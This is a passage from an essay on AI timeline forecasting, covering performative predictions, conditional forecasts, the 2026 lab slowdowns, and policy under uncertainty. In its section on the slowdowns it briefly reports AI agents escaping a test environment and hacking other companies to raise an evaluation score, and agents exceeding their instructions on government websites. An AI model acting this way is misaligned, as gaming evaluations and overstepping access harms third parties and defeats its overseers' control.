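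- If the rest still takes ten years, HLMI arrives after 13 years.
- If the rest speeds up in the same proportion, it arrives after six.
- If the slow part was other work that takes twenty years and had been going on all along, the date doesn't move.

All three are consistent with the same mistake about benchmarks. Erdil has long expected high benchmark scores but not general superiority soon after, because he thinks the scores are weaker evidence about the rest of the work. He needn't change his mind when a score is high, but someone who expected slow progress on the tests should. Coding is a partial exception, because better coding could speed up research on everything else.

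The available data also suggest that being good at short-range forecasting doesn't make someone's long-range forecasts more credible. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Both tests were short, so a difference could still appear.

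Until machines surpass humans, every predicted date that has passed will have been wrong, whether the event is a year away or will never happen. The failed predictions since the 1960s are therefore a good reason to distrust confident forecasters, but a poor reason to think that the next predicted date will also be wrong.

Successes can mislead in the same way. If forty people each pick a different year from 2001 to 2040 and the event happens in one of them, somebody will be exactly right even if they were all guessing. Hassabis's remark about Navier–Stokes looks impressive now, but we would need to see all his other predictions to judge him fairly. A success is easier to interpret if people named the test beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that sceptics could once say that AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He does not think they can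 say this about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had often named in advance as a warning sign.

The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

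## Forecasting an event that people can hasten or prevent

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of machine intelligence can affect whether and when the event happens, because its readers include the people who build, fund and regulate AI. An investor who believes that machines will surpass humans by 2030 may pay for another data centre, which brings the date forward. A senator who believes the same forecast may try to ban the research.

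The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, made the same contrast with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what anyone predicts. His main example was a healthy bank in 1932 that is ruined when depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. A self-defeating prophecy, which he called "suicidal", leads people to act in ways that make it fail.

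Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. In a bank run, for example, the depositors think the bank was failing all along. Few AI forecasts meet that standard, since investors know that AI needs money. But Biggs also gives a test that works for any forecast, which is whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else.

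Nobody can run that test on machine intelligence, because machines will surpass humans at most once. If they do so in 2030 after years of heavy spending, forecasters who predicted that date may have understood the technology, or their forecast may have helped raise the money. If governments slow AI down because of a forecast for 2028 and the event comes in 2035, the forecast will look like a mistake. Similarly, few computers failed when the date changed to 2000, and people disagreed about whether the warnings had been exaggerated or programmers' repairs had worked.

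### Can a published forecast be correct?

A forecast can change what people do and still be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that if forecasters know how people will react, they can look for a number that is still correct after the reaction. Herbert Simon reached the same result for election forecasts in the same year. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*.

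Let $P$ be the published probability and $R(P)$ the real probability once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

$$R(P) = P$$

Such a $P$ must exist if the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability does, and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump. On a graph, the curve of $R$ then starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 1 on the right, so it must meet the diagonal line on which the two numbers are equal.

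Suppose that a respected panel publishes a probability that machines will surpass humans by 2035. If high forecasts alarm governments, each ten percentage points added to the forecast might lower the real probability by five points. The same increase might raise it by five points if high forecasts attract investors instead.

| The panel publishes | Real chance if readers slow AI down | Real chance if readers speed AI up |
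|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| **40%** | **40%** | **40%** |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |

The correct forecast is 40% in both versions. If a panel published 60% to alarmed governments, its forecast would be twice the real figure.

The result does not always apply, because the real chance can fail to vary continuously with the forecast. If a government bans advanced AI whenever the published figure is above 50%, the real chance might be 70% for every forecast up to 50% and 10% for every forecast above it, so no forecast would be correct. If the panel is unsure where the government's limit lies, the jump becomes a steep slope and a correct forecast exists again. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow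 class of data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the panel has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would need to know the whole reaction to their forecast, including how far people will believe them. If governments in the example reacted only half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 48%. Nobody knows nearly that much about how people will react to AI forecasts.

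There can also be several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The newspaper cannot use accuracy to choose among them, and its choice partly determines whether the bank survives.

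They also show that rewarding accuracy does not guarantee honesty here. Normally a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. In the version of the AI example where readers speed AI up, an honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24. Publishing 0% lowers the real chance to 20% and gives an expected score of 0.20, which is better because lower Brier scores are more accurate. The panel improves its score by discouraging investors, which makes the outcome easier to predict. One member of a large survey has too little influence for this to matter, but a famous forecaster, or an AI system that everybody consults, might have enough.

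### Forecasts with a condition attached

Most forecasters avoid predicting political reactions by making their forecasts conditional. The AI Impacts surveys assume that nothing badly disrupts science. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR (AI that can replace a company's researchers) in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for such a slowdown. These positions are consistent, but anyone who wants to know what will happen has to allow for the chance that a slowdown occurs.

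Suppose that SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is

$$0.70 \times 0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.45$$

or 45%. If the chance of a slowdown is 60%, it falls to 30%.

The calculation is easy to get wrong, because governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing fast. Imagine that AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, which leads to SAR in 2027 unless a slowdown prevents it, or on a slow path, which does not. Governments slow AI down in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. A forecaster who thinks only about the technology would say 50% "assuming no slowdown". But in most of the futures without a slowdown, AI was on the slow path and nobody saw much reason to act:

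$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

The chance of no slowdown is 65%, so the overall chance of SAR is 65% of 31%, or 20%. Using the forecaster's 50% instead of 31% would give about 33%. Readers therefore need to know whether a forecast describes what AI could do if everyone left it alone, or what usually happens in the futures where everyone does leave it alone.

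If a slowdown happens, people usually void the forecast, much as a bookmaker refunds bets on a cancelled match. That is fair, but it treats someone who said 95% the same as someone who said 5%. It also gives a forecaster who is likely to miss their date a reason to argue that the condition failed. If a company deliberately starts one training run six weeks late, people could argue for years about whether that slowdown was "substantial", though it would excuse a miss of about six weeks at most.

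It would be better to define the slowdown in advance and ask for its probability, as well as the probability of the event with and without it. In the 60% example, suppose that the slowdown happens and SAR does not arrive. The forecaster's 30% for the slowdown gets a Brier score of 0.49, and the 10% for SAR with a slowdown gets 0.01. Only the 60% for SAR without a slowdown goes unscored. Any predictions about benchmark results before the slowdown can still be scored.

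### The slowdowns of 2026

During 2026 it became much less safe to assume that the condition in these forecasts would hold. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

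OpenAI did slow down briefly. Heath (2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training. OpenAI paused again in September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

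These pauses hardly affect a long-range forecast. If one company stops training for a few weeks, the date moves by a few weeks at most.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve AI. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

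Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and an extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can keep working with its previous model while it waits.

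The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to their summary, it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. This threshold is far below Bostrom's definition and not obviously above Legg's Minimal AGI, so the law would forbid roughly the event that many forecasters are trying to date.

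### Competition

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead.

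Financial incentives push in the same direction. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, mentions the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

AI companies may be in what game theorists call an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race whatever the others do, so only penalties can stop it. In an assurance game, each company would slow down if it could be sure that the others would. Palacio-Vera calls people who behave this way "trackers" and shows that expectations among them are self-fulfilling. If AI companies are trackers, a widely believed forecast that nobody will slow down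 helps to make itself true, and inspectors who can prove that everyone has slowed down might be enough to change the outcome. The letter is consistent with either game. Amodei's decision to let outside evaluators into Anthropic makes more sense in an assurance game, though it also brings good publicity.

### What LEAP expected from governments

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Panelists who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

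Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count towards the question, because Anthropic had already released the models. Nolan reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Whether or not that meets the question's exact terms, the forecast of 25% by 2028 now looks low.

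But a company that cannot sell a model can still use it for research, so restricting a model's release does not necessarily restrict development. Because LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, such a restriction could delay LEAP's AGI without delaying HLMI or SAR.

### Who gains from which date

AI companies have an interest in forecasting early dates, which attract investors and staff, but early dates also attract regulators. Even a plan to slow down can please shareholders. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published such a plan, though the plan may not have been the reason. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of hype and of seeking rules that would suit it.

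Advocates of a pause also need the date to be close, since few voters will support an emergency measure against something expected in 2060. Critics who have spent years calling AI overhyped would be embarrassed to shorten their forecasts, and some enthusiasts would be embarrassed to lengthen theirs.

None of this shows that a forecast is wrong, but it does affect how much one learns from hearing it. Suppose a company would announce a date before 2030 with 90% probability if it expected one, and with 80% probability if it did not. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the company expected such a date should raise that to only about 53% after the announcement. The announcement is weak evidence, but it is not evidence against an early date. The LEAP panelists who dismissed what Hassabis said about the Millennium Prize problems should have given it some weight.

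It is also hard to tell whether advocates' forecasts led to their advocacy or the reverse. People who think dangerous machines are a year away will naturally call for a pause, so the forecast may explain the advocacy. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecast dates later, which would have been strange if they had cared only about creating urgency.

Interests matter most where outsiders cannot check the evidence. A benchmark result that anyone can reproduce is equally good whoever publishes it. But outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and a company with a stake in the findings decided what the public could see.

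### Deciding without knowing the date

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This rules out preparing only for the median forecast year.

Some decisions can be made without forecasting a date. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government wants inspectors who can check what AI companies are training. Recruiting them takes two years, and they cost $1 billion a year. If machines surpass humans before the inspectors are ready, the expected extra damage is $100 billion. Delaying recruitment by a year saves $1 billion but leaves one more year without inspectors, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that machines surpass humans in that year is below 1%. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate and a median of 2060 puts the chance at about 2% a year and should favor recruiting now. A forecaster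 with a median of 2028 should too, but will also want a faster measure, because the inspectors would not be ready until the end of that year.

A slowdown is a harder decision, because it sacrifices more and its value depends on timing. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown that delays cures will lead to similar deaths. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Starting too early can also weaken later warnings, because people who accept a burdensome pause for 2027 may ignore the next warning if nothing happens.

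The harm from acting too late could be far larger and impossible to reverse. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The eight-point difference doesn't measure how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk, because progress might be slow because the technology is hard, rather than because companies that could build dangerous systems are holding back. A slowdown might also only postpone the danger, unless people use the time well.

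Under this much uncertainty, it makes sense to spend money early on tools for slowing AI development, and to decide whether to use them when there is better evidence. This is roughly what the employees' letter requested. If machines take another fifty years to surpass biological intelligence, the money will have done little. The main risk is that a body with the power to halt AI training could misuse it, for instance to protect one country's companies from their rivals, so the rules for using that power would need as much work as the tools.
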